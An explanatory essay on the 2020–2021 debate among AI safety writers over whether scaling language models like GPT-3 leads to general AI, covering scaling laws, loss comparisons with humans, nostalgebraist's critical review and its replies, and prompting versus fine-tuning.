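# Doubts among AI safety researchers that scaled language models lead to general AI

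## What did GPT-3 show, and why did some expect general AI from it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In May 2020 the company OpenAI announced one called GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but otherwise built in almost the same way. It could translate, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers, although it was trained only to predict text, mostly from the internet. Some people who saw the results began to ask whether scaling up the same method much further would produce general AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Others, who took the dangers of such an AI just as seriously, thought it would not.

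They argued mostly on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and on its sister site the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some were independent bloggers, several of whom used pseudonyms. Others worked on safety at laboratories such as OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, or at foundations that paid for safety research. They all read the same texts. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, began an issue of the weekly Alignment Newsletter by summarising *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, and added that the newsletter gave personal views, not DeepMind's. The scaling hypothesis, the idea at the centre of the dispute, is that general intelligence will emerge from simple networks once they are large enough and their training data varied enough.

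People often conflated two claims. The first was that scaling text prediction far enough would produce general AI by itself. The second was that general AI would include a language model, combined with other kinds of training and other tools. Leo Gao, who posted as bmk, held something like the second view in *Building AGI Using Language Models*. Gao granted that GPT-3 was not general AI, and that neither it nor any later GPT would remember past interactions or follow goals. But Gao argued that a language model was a far better starting point than a chess program, which is limited to chess, because natural language encodes information about the entire world.

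### Predicting the next token

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. GPT models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers, in which the computation at each position in the text can use information from earlier positions. The output depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed afterward.

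Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit per token with base-2 logarithms, or 0.69 nats with natural logarithms. Bits and nats are two units for the same quantity, and some of the confusion about GPT-3 came from mixing them.

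Before GPT-3, researchers mostly adapted language models to practical tasks by fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on thousands of examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested few-shot prompting instead. In this method, a person gives the model solved examples of the task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Its weights do not change. GPT-3's training also did not include reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward for the results and adjusts its weights to earn more reward.

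### The model and its results

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for GPT-2. OpenAI kept GPT-2's architecture, except that in alternate layers each position draws on only part of the earlier text. The network has 96 layers and a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text it can take into account at one time. It trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of them came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from pages linked on Reddit, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens to show the effect of size alone.

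On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one solved example and 71.2% with many. These scores beat fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with few-shot prompting, about 18 points above the previous record. Given a definition of the invented verb "to screeg", it wrote a passable sentence using the past tense "screeghed". Oddly, though, it did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

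The later argument relied less on individual scores than on a trend across 42 benchmarks, in which solved examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at picking up a task from the prompt. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. They suspected that the answer varies by task, since translation must come from training but using a nonsense word probably does not. Some readers found the evidence less impressive than its framing, but those who were impressed could point out that this ability had improved with scale even though OpenAI had built nothing into the network for learning from examples.

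The OpenAI team that built GPT-3 published several of the main doubts about scaling before the debate began. Their paper notes among its limitations that the training objective gives every token equal weight, whether important or trivial, that a useful assistant takes actions towards a goal rather than only predicting, and that a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. They concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and named reinforcement learning, learning from human judgments, and images as likely additions.

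### The scaling law

Four months before GPT-3, another OpenAI team published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained transformers with between under a thousand and 1.5 billion parameters and found that a model's loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power, as long as the other two do not limit it. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the network, such as whether it is deep or wide, hardly mattered within broad limits.

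GPT-3 was a test of those formulas well outside the range that had produced them. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two further orders of magnitude in computing power and saw only a slight departure from it, if any. Their fitted law is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing 10^15 operations per second gets through in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of them. Branwen put the numbers in:

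- For GPT-3, C = 3,640, so C^(−0.048) is about 0.675 and the loss is about 1.73.
- For a model with a thousand times the computing power, C = 3,640,000, so C^(−0.048) is about 0.484 and the loss is about 1.24.

The exponent is small. Ten times more computing power reduces the loss by only about 10%, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times more. People were impressed that the line stayed straight. Branwen had expected it to start bending at around 100 billion parameters, because several other large models of 2019 and 2020 had seemed to bring diminishing returns. GPT-3 went well past that point without a noticeable change. The trend also held on test data from outside OpenAI. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public collection of varied text, includes measurements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on that collection. Neither model had trained on it, and the larger models again improved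 along a regular curve "without diminishing returns".

Because text contains some real unpredictability, Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero, although they saw no sign of this yet. A more serious problem is that the formula predicts only the loss, and not what a model with a loss of 1.24 can do that a model at 1.73 cannot. Branwen raised that question in the essay and answered, "I don't know."

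### What a predictor has to learn

To explain why someone might expect a lower loss to bring intelligence, Branwen follows a model through its training and asks at each stage what it has left to learn. The essay makes clear that its figures, given in bits per character, are only illustrative. They come from experience with older, smaller networks that processed text one character at a time.

An untrained language model needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Once it learns that *e* is more common than *z* and that a space appears every few letters, it needs about 5. Learning which words exist lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together (such as "Washington" after "Jefferson") lowers it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences before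 it contradicts itself, for example by treating a living character as dead.

From here on, the mistakes most obvious to a reader barely affect the loss. If a model writes that Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, the error is a single letter, and a model that always got such pronouns right would gain less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. Keeping track of who is dead would gain far less, because it so rarely comes up. Branwen therefore reckons that the last small fractions of the loss contain most of what we would call understanding: cause and effect, what happens to ice cream in a freezer, what each of a dozen schemers at a dinner table believes about the others. According to the essay, people achieve about 0.7 bits per character. A model that matched them on every string of text would have to understand everything they understand, because any gap would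 make its predictions worse on some text.

Branwen thought that a network memorises early in training, but that memorising eventually stops helping. A table of remembered sums is easier for a network to find than a procedure for addition. But the internet contains more sums than a network can store, so the table grows and still leaves errors, and eventually the most efficient way to predict arithmetic is to do arithmetic. Few-shot learning would arise for the same reason, because across thousands of slightly different tasks, working out the task from the context is more effective than learning a separate trick for each. This was a conjecture about what goes on inside GPT-3, and Branwen described the underlying questions as heavily debated.

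Branwen also listed reasons to doubt the scaling argument, which had always felt like a magic trick. Theorists know plenty of procedures that are intelligent in principle but need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. The models might be too small by a hundred orders of magnitude, or transformers might be the wrong design for abstraction and level off at a poor standard however large they grew. Or a model might use all its capacity to store more facts and never learn the deeper patterns. This list covers most of the objections that other people raised over the following year. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because the scaling curve had held and new abilities had come with it. That is good evidence against the worry that scaling would fail at once, but much weaker evidence that it won't fail later, and most of the doubts were about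 later failure.

### How far was GPT-3 from human level?

The figures of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 0.7 for people are in different units, so the gap between them doesn't show how far the model was from human performance. The human figure is in bits per character, while Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats per token, and GPT-3's scaling law follows their convention.

Dividing GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token by 0.693 gives 2.50 bits per token. The main dataset in the scaling-law experiments held 96 gigabytes of text and 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averages about 4.2 bytes, or about 4.2 characters in English. GPT-3's loss is therefore roughly 0.60 bits per character, below the human 0.7. The hypothetical model with a thousand times the computing power would reach 0.43. In the LessWrong thread *Where Is Human Level on Text Prediction? (GPTs Task)*, one participant used four characters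 per token, got 0.62, and concluded that GPT-3 was probably well above human level.

I wouldn't rely on the second decimal place, because the result would be 0.83 with three characters per token, and the human estimates are even less precise.

 

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of English texts and estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. His texts were quite different from GPT-3's. In the same thread, Branwen objected that people were comparing results from different datasets, and said GPT-3 was still well short of human performance.

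The mix-up affected a forecast in a note to the essay. Branwen assumed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, set human level at a loss of 0.86, and calculated that reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power. That would have cost some $10 trillion in 2020, and Branwen's two rough extrapolations put it within reach in 2027 or 2038. But 0.86 nats per token is about 0.30 bits per character, half of Shannon's lowest estimate for people, so a model with that loss would predict text far better than a human.

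A similar error makes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 look larger than it was. The essay states that the loss fell by half, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. In nats, the loss fell from 2.3 to 1.73, or about a quarter. If anything, this correction helps Branwen's case, because the projected fall from 1.73 to 1.24 is 28%, slightly larger than the one that caused the excitement about GPT-3.

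In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants read passages of web text and guess each next token, with the right answer shown after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. A second experiment asked people how likely one token was compared with another. They again did worse than small models, but people are poor at stating calibrated probabilities, which probably made them look worse at prediction than they are.

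Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between writing and predicting. A person can write well with only one reasonable continuation in mind, but a model that predicts well must assign accurate probabilities to all the plausible ones. Knowing spelling habits, rare names and stock phrases helps the model do this, even though readers don't care about them.

This weakens one version of the argument. The person who opened the LessWrong thread had worried that predicting internet text as well as a human might require human-level general AI, in which case a few more rounds of scaling would produce it. If GPT-3 was already better than people at prediction and still had trouble with a question about cheese in a fridge, that worry was mistaken, and the same person said that general AI then looked further off. The experiments support this conclusion, since they show that human-level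 loss is not a sign of human-level ability. They don't refute the claim about perfect prediction, because a model that caught every pattern in human writing would still need the abilities behind the writing. But human-level loss can no longer serve as a milestone, and nobody can tell from the loss curve how close a given model is to having those abilities.

### The argument in four steps

In July 2020, the LessWrong writer orthonormal argued from the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, rather than from the loss, that scaling might lead to general AI. In an essay called *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, orthonormal suggested that networks of this design pass through something like developmental stages as they grow, and that a moderate number of further stages might cover everything still missing. Orthonormal had previously thought that one or two conceptual breakthroughs were needed, but now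 thought the number might be zero, so GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough for "transformative AI". This meant an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which need not match people at everything. Orthonormal was unsure how many stages were left and offered the idea as plausible, not as established. Two models are also very little evidence for a sequence of stages.

The clearest statement of the whole case came from somebody who rejected it. The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out what the enthusiasts had to believe, crediting Branwen and Gao among others with versions of the argument. The draft dates from July 2021 and went online that November, with a warning that its author no longer fully stood by all of it. The steps are these:

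1. The loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data. This takes no new ideas, except perhaps in hardware, so somebody will do it.
2. The loss could fall very far, perhaps all the way to the true randomness of text that remains when a model has found every pattern, however hard.
3. A model that had found every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities. It could write a textbook of advanced mathematics, or play every part in a debate among the world's leading economists, because failing to do so would cost it some loss.
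4. Abilities arrive fast enough along the way to matter.

Nost accepted everything except the claim about speed. Even if enough scaling must produce general AI, a model might need ten times more computing power to become noticeably smarter, or it might need 10^100 times more, and the scaling curves are informative about the coming years only in the first case. The abilities that matter might also depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Enthusiasts cited GPT-3 being plainly smarter than GPT-2 as evidence on speed, but Nost doubted that it was. The complaint that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing and the dispute over whether larger models gain new abilities or only make fewer mistakes are both part of this disagreement.

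Other doubters questioned earlier steps in the argument. The loss would stop falling if good text ran out, however powerful the hardware. It would also level off, with the hardest patterns still unlearned, if a transformer's fixed number of layers kept it from reasoning its way to something new, though nost conceded that there was little evidence either way on where that would happen.

The objections about goals, memory and reinforcement learning are that, even though a perfect predictor would know an enormous amount, knowing how texts continue does not amount to pursuing an aim through a long task or learning from experience after training has ended. These objections count against relying on text prediction alone, but much less against a general AI that includes a language model. On whether GPT was part of AGI, Branwen wrote "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined a much larger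 transformer, trained on video as well as text, as the backbone of an agent that learns by reinforcement and plans how to do thousands of tasks. In 2020 Branwen called such schemes farfetched by the standards of the day. A note added to the passage in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes."

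## Why did an early reader call the GPT-3 paper disappointing?

Nostalgebraist (2020), the blogger who later summarised the case for scaling in four steps, posted a harsh review of the GPT-3 paper on LessWrong in late May 2020, right after the paper came out. The review, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, called it "about the least interesting transformer paper one can imagine in 2020". It drew 43 comments, several hostile.

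The reviewer was not sceptical of the technology. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text and used it to run a bot that had published over 5,000 posts on the blogging site Tumblr. For each post, GPT-2 wrote 10 to 20 candidates and a second model scored them by predicted reader engagement. He complained that OpenAI had a fascinating object and had measured the dullest things about it. In the comments he compared himself to a dog owner who criticises the methods of a study on whether dogs feel empathy, and then has to argue with people who think he doubts that dogs feel it.

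### A bigger GPT-2

His first complaint was that the model contained no new idea. He argued that GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed how much a transformer gains from size before people knew this, but that by 2020 it was common knowledge. Several groups had already built transformers larger than GPT-2, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and he thought any of these deserved the name GPT-3 as much as OpenAI's model did.

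He was right that OpenAI had barely changed the design from GPT-2 to GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers, calls the two models "functionally similar".

The argument from size is weaker. GPT-2 had about five times as many parameters as the largest model before it in his list, and GPT-3 had ten times as many as the 17-billion-parameter model. If people could learn something important from a fivefold increase, they might from a tenfold one too, and nobody could know without trying. The participants in that discussion found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave Brown and colleagues an outstanding paper award.

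### The benchmark scores

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions. GPT-2 had done passably on some of these without being trained for them, and nostalgebraist had enjoyed that as one enjoys a child prodigy, though the scores themselves did not matter to him. The GPT-3 paper reported dozens of scores, and he thought this was starting to look like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

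Even by that standard he found the results ordinary. His main example was SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests that researchers had put together because transformers had made the previous set, GLUE, too easy. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 32 solved examples of each task. They compared it with the best system on record and with BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018 with about 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. The scores are percentages:

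| Test | GPT-3 | BERT-Large | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| COPA: pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD: fill in a name missing from a news story | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| WSC: work out what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC: questions with several right answers | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
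| CB: does a text commit its writer to a claim? | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 finished 17 points behind the SuperGLUE record and less than 3 points ahead of a model nearly 600 times smaller. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also names SuperGLUE as a benchmark where GPT-3 failed to beat systems built for the task. GPT-3's scores varied widely within the benchmark. It placed second on the COPA leaderboard but scored no better than chance on WiC. Brown and colleagues noticed that the weak scores came mostly from tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They suspected the architecture was the cause, because a GPT model reads only from left to right, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides.

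Nostalgebraist also looked for signs that GPT-3 improves with every example in the prompt, which would have impressed him. The first plot he found showed the SuperGLUE score against the number of examples, and he saw "a pretty flat line" after the first example. A second plot, which he had missed, gave stronger evidence, since large models improved more with examples than small ones at removing stray symbols from a word. He acknowledged this but still thought it showed little about understanding language.

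The appendix to the paper gives figures that roughly match his description. On the development questions, a separate set from those in the table, GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32. The first example added 10.7 points and the next 31 added 4.3. But over half of the first gain comes from WiC alone. With no examples, GPT-3 scored zero on WiC, where guessing would get half the questions right, which suggests a fault in the wording or the scoring. One example brought it up to chance. Without WiC, the first example adds about 5 points and the other 31 about 4, so the line does rise slowly, but the first example stands out much less than it does in the full average.

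He found only one experiment remarkable, a test in which GPT-3 had to use invented words such as "screeg" in a sentence. Linguists give children tasks like this, and earlier language software had trouble with them. He could not understand why OpenAI had tried it only six times without comparing model sizes, when it had used larger samples and compared sizes for some 40 tasks that interested him less.

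The true number is five, because a person wrote the first of the six sentences to set the pattern. Brown and colleagues say they left out no attempts and repeated none, and all five sentences were at least plausible. Five is too few to establish much, since a model that succeeded only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty. His criticism here was entirely fair, but unlike the rest of his review, it means the paper may have understated the model's ability.

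### A prediction and its confirmation

The most popular reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote often about AI forecasting. He argued that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that the same architecture would become more capable and more general as it grew, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. Calling the result a rehash ignored that a prediction is worth more once it is confirmed. Branwen was less patient and called the critic "basically Reviewer #3", the unreasonable referee of academic jokes. He pointed out that half the graphs in the paper already compared results with no examples, one example and many, so the complaint that OpenAI had neglected the question was weak.

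The longest exchange was with the commenter dxu, who asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters before seeing one. If he had no clear expectation, his lack of surprise was only hindsight. He answered that he would have expected better text prediction, similar gains on other tasks, and results still far behind fine-tuned models on most of those tasks. dxu thought this amounted to saying that trends continue for some unknown distance, which almost no result could contradict. Nostalgebraist had given no view on how far language models were from human reasoning, or at what size their progress might level off.

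That is a reasonable criticism of the first two expectations, but the third could have been wrong and was not. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, GPT-3 scored 69.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 93.0. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic about a passage, the scores were 36.5 and 89.1. Still, he stated all of this after the results were out, and dxu's explanation of them also came afterward.

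dxu also argued that he was confusing how useful a result is with how much people can learn from it. BERT was useful at once, and nobody disputed that GPT-3 was an impractical way to answer reading questions. It could still be good evidence about what the next model would do. In reply he considered where few-shot prompting would lead if models kept growing, and came to three conclusions:

- As a practical tool it had no future, because people would always prefer fine-tuning.
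- It did not show that transformers can reason about anything whatever, because scores varied so widely between tasks even though the loss fell smoothly.
- It would not do as a component of general AI, because on most tasks the scores were not clearly heading towards human level. If transformers had a role there, developers would need a better way to get answers out of them, such as fine-tuning, or they would have to use other models.

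This was more than he had claimed in the review. The last conclusion allows for a general AI built on a language model, and he objects to one particular way of using the model.

### Were the jumps signal or noise?

His second and third conclusions depended on how he read the graphs in the appendix. On many tasks, he said, the curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well below the fine-tuned systems. On others, including BoolQ, CB and WSC, the curve was so noisy that a larger model might help a lot or not at all. He found the results on COPA and translation more encouraging.

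dxu saw something else in the same graphs. On eight tasks performance had stayed flat or erratic across the smaller models and then shot up, in several cases only at the largest size. A flat curve might therefore mean that the architecture was wrong for the task, or it might mean that the model was not yet big enough, and nothing in the paper ruled out the second. Nostalgebraist first thought the point "fair and important". Then he went back to the graphs and decided that the jumps were the kind of bouncing around one gets from too few test questions. He didn't think further argument about how to read the plots would be productive, and the two of them left it there.

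Neither of them did the arithmetic, although it settles a good part of the dispute. Brown and colleagues estimate that on a test with 1,500 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 1.2 points (one standard deviation). This figure shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. It can be set against the gains between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3 itself, both with few-shot prompting:

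- Three-digit addition went from 8.4% to 80.4% on 2,000 problems. Chance accounts for about one point.
- Removing stray symbols from words went from 27.3% to 67.2% on 10,000 words, which is just as clear.
- BoolQ went from 70.2% to 77.5% on about 3,300 questions, again far more than chance allows. But when the models saw no examples, the score fell from 66.2% to 60.5% over the same step, so something else, perhaps the wording of the prompt, can move it nearly as far.
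- CB went from 66.1% to 82.1%, which looks dramatic. The development set has only 56 questions, though, so GPT-3 got 46 right where the smaller model got 37. Chance moves each score by 5 or 6 points, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters had already reached 69.6%.
- WSC did not move. Both models scored 75.0%, although dxu had listed it as improving steadily all the way up.

The jump in arithmetic was real, so he was wrong if he meant to count it as noise. He was right to distrust CB, though, and WSC doesn't support dxu's case. The word "sudden" may also be misleading. Each of the smaller models is about two or three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual change across that gap would look like a jump at the last point. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a LessWrong post that tried to extrapolate the same appendix, warns that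 eight model sizes leave large uncertainty about any trend.

One of the flat curves, the one for WiC, also turned out to be less informative than he had assumed. WiC was his first example of a gap that prompting was unlikely to close, and Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings without success. Another commenter later reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt, with no fine-tuning. A poor few-shot score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that nobody has yet found a prompt that works.

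dxu thought the reader was contradicting himself. The reader had called it "utterly unsurprising" that better text prediction brought better benchmark scores, yet he doubted that few-shot prompting would ever catch up with fine-tuning. He replied that transformers already contained a great deal of knowledge, even at GPT-2's size, and that fine-tuning was a very good way to draw it out, even with small datasets, while putting examples in a prompt was a worse way. The two claims are compatible if the limit lies in the prompting method rather than the model.

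BERT and T5, a similar Google model, learn by filling in gaps in a text rather than by predicting what comes next. Nostalgebraist later estimated that such a model was competitive with a GPT model roughly a hundred times its size. The paper's own results fall on both sides of that estimate. BERT-Large came within 3 points of GPT-3's SuperGLUE average with about 1/580 of the parameters, and T5 held the record on COPA and ReCoRD with about 1/16. But BERT and T5 were also fine-tuned on large sets of labelled examples, while GPT-3 was given 32 examples per task. OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3 for the paper, so nobody could say how much of the factor of a hundred came from the training task and how much from the fine-tuning. Nostalgebraist admitted that the comparison was not like for like.

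### How far it moved his readers

Some commenters gave numbers for how much the paper had changed their minds. One had half believed that larger transformers would keep improving, but suspected that an unknown catch would stop them. This reader's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90%, while their probability that "some sort of transformative AI" was less than five years away rose from about 20% to 30%. The five years ended in May 2025 without a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is consistent with a 30% forecast. More importantly, a reader could become nearly certain that scaling worked and still think general AI fairly unlikely to come soon.

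Another commenter made a much larger change, from under 30% to over 60%, in their probability that scaling current techniques would lead to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. They cited dxu's list of jumps and GPT-3's success at tasks that seemed to need reasoning and not just language. They had tried many ways of getting GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic and had always failed. Their update therefore relied on the disputed graphs, but partly on the arithmetic results, which are the most solid part of those graphs. They also predicted that a model ten to a hundred times larger would almost certainly be able to use calculus and trigonometry, given a few examples.

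A third estimate in the thread was a 10% chance that merely scaling up existing architectures would produce general AI. When asked how to build general AI, the same commenter still suggested using a language model, combining GPT-3 with reinforcement learning and taking the reward from a chatbot's conversations with millions of users.

Nostalgebraist had hoped to limit such updates. He expected the name GPT-3 to cause a lot of hype and admitted that he took a critical tone "to cut that hype off at the pass". One commenter objected that readers can use an expert's honest taste even when they disagree with it, but if the expert adjusts his tone to steer other people's opinions, it's harder to tell what he thinks of the paper.

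### What he took back

At the end of 2021, nostalgebraist reviewed his post and decided it held up well. He still thought OpenAI had mostly used GPT-3 to reproduce what BERT could do, when it could probably have shown the model doing things no earlier system had done. He wrote that if the news was that a 175-billion-parameter model could match BERT, that was if anything an argument against prompting. He also still objected to the paper's description of few-shot prompting as "meta-learning", or learning how to learn, which he thought had confused people about whether the examples teach the model a task or only show it which task to do.

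He withdrew the complaint about the name, which he now called inane, and the line about the least interesting transformer paper. He said GPT-3 had crossed a larger gap in scale than earlier models, and it was valuable to know what happens there "even if what happens is 'nothing especially novel'". This concedes most of what Kokotajlo had argued. The original post had treated it as settled that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones. The reader still believed this in 2021, and argued in an essay that November that scaling mostly serves to "de-noise" abilities already present in small models. But he accepted that he had been too confident and that other people had never agreed on it.

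He admitted that he had misjudged OpenAI's intentions. He had taken few-shot prompting as a way to demonstrate what the model knew, and had thought it uncharitable to suppose that anyone meant it as a practical method. He was "blindsided" when OpenAI released its API, a service that let programmers send GPT-3 a prompt over the internet and get its continuation back. When he reread the GPT-2 paper, he found that it had treated the idea seriously too.

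### Prompting against fine-tuning, five years on

His forecast that people would "always" prefer fine-tuning came from his own work. He tended to find that spending a few days preparing labelled examples of a problem worked better than anything he could do without them. Prompting meant searching for the right wording instead, usually gave worse results and needed a far larger model. In 2020 the scores supported his view, and in the thread he was still "bearish" on prompting after learning about the API.

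It was wrong as a forecast of what people would do. By 2025 and 2026, people ordinarily used language models by typing a request, and most of them had never fine-tuned anything. Programmers who build software on these models usually start with a prompt too. Updated versions of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) teach prompting as a standard technique. They also cover research from 2022 which found that a model solves more problems when the prompt includes worked reasoning, or just the words "Let's think step by step". His comparison had left out such gains, which a user can get by adding a sentence to the prompt.

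He had also compared prompting with fine-tuning on a single task that somebody needs done well and often. His reasoning still applies to such tasks, and companies do fine-tune smaller models for narrow jobs that they run in large volumes. But most of what people ask of a language model is one-time work, such as rewriting a letter or finding a bug, and nobody would spend days labelling examples for that. In the thread he had considered whether prompting might be valuable as a flexible, general tool, and said that it didn't sound promising to him.

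The method in the GPT-3 paper did not become the standard one either. Before releasing a chatbot to the public, its developer now fine-tunes the model on examples of instructions followed well, then trains it further with reinforcement learning, some of it based on human judgments. This is why a plain request now usually works without 32 solved examples. Brown and colleagues had suggested both kinds of training in 2020. *scaling hypothesis revisited*, a retrospective on Branwen's website from about two years later, credits fine-tuning as well as better prompting with "really striking gains". The developer fine-tunes the model once for all users, whereas nostalgebraist had expected each user to do it for each task. So he was wrong about how people would use these models, but his third conclusion, that a raw text predictor needs a better way to get answers out of it, describes fairly well what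 developers went on to build.

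## Do bigger models gain new abilities, or only make fewer mistakes?

OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic by putting 50 solved sums in the prompt before each question. The examples helped, though Nostalgebraist could not see why they would. Nostalgebraist argued that a model that can add already knows what the plus sign means, and that a model that can't add is unlikely to learn how from 50 sums. For a model that can add, the fiftieth sum would add almost nothing to the first 49, except to help rule out an odd version of addition in which "52" means 37.

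He considered two explanations. GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, so that the examples in the prompt only show it which ability to use. Or it might be able to work out the rules of any small formal system from examples, including addition. That ability would be close to general intelligence, and he doubted that a text predictor had it. Some commenters were convinced that GPT-3 did, because its scores rose so much when the prompt contained examples. One called it "the first ever proto-AGI".

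Much of the case for scaling depends on which explanation is right. A model that recognises familiar tasks will do them better as it grows, but one that can work out unfamiliar rules could go on to do tasks that nobody has written about.

### Made-up arithmetic

Nostalgebraist suggested testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetic", in which the symbols have non-standard meanings. If the model was reasoning about rules, he expected it to do far better than chance, and about as well as on real arithmetic or a bit worse. In that case, its scores should also depend more on how complicated the made-up system is than on how closely it resembles the real one.

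A commenter sketched such a prompt. It would introduce a made-up operation, @, give examples such as 3@7 = 8 and 4@4 = 3, and then ask for 2@7. The commenter didn't state a rule, but several fit. One is to multiply the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 13. Three times seven is 21, which leaves 8, and four times four is 16, which leaves 3. On this rule 2@7 is 1. Another is *a* + 2*b* − 9, which also gives 8 and 3 but makes 2@7 equal to 7. One more example, such as 5@6, would decide between them, since the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 8. Each example in this prompt can rule out possible rules, unlike the fiftieth sum in OpenAI's prompt.

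dxu, who had argued with him about the graphs, replied that plenty of people would fail this test, and that IQ tests use similar puzzles for that reason. So a failure would not prove that GPT-3 had no general reasoning. A success would be much more informative, because it's hard to recognise a rule that somebody has just invented.

### Why scale might only remove noise

In a July 2021 draft signed as nost, he argued more broadly that bigger models would make fewer mistakes without becoming smart in any new way. He thought most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models, such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and that later models had mainly made the same strengths more reliable.

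His reasoning starts from the logarithm in the loss. If a model handles some kind of text badly and gives the right token a probability of only 1%, raising this to 2% reduces the loss on that token by 0.69 nats. Going from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 0.02. So training reduces the loss most by improving the model where it is worst, and the training text contains a little of everything, from physics preprints to fan fiction. He concluded that a growing model spreads its extra capacity over all its skills and becomes passable at each one as early as it can. After that it improves gradually, from seeming to understand something 10% of the time to 11%. The one exception he knew of was GPT-3's arithmetic. He thought people expect sudden jumps because children learn that way, going from not understanding something at all to understanding it fully a year or two later.

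This matched his experience with his Tumblr bot, which he had moved from a model with 774 million parameters to ones with 1.5, 2.7 and 6.1 billion. He could hardly tell each model from the one before. Over the whole range, the bot seemed a little smarter and took longer, on average, to stop making sense, but he couldn't name anything it had learned to do.

The argument relies on his undefended assumption that a skill can always be improved slightly. A model that has learned half of the procedure for carrying digits may get hardly any more sums right than one that has learned none of it, in which case training has no small improvement to reward. That would explain why arithmetic was his exception, and other skills that need a complete procedure might behave the same way.

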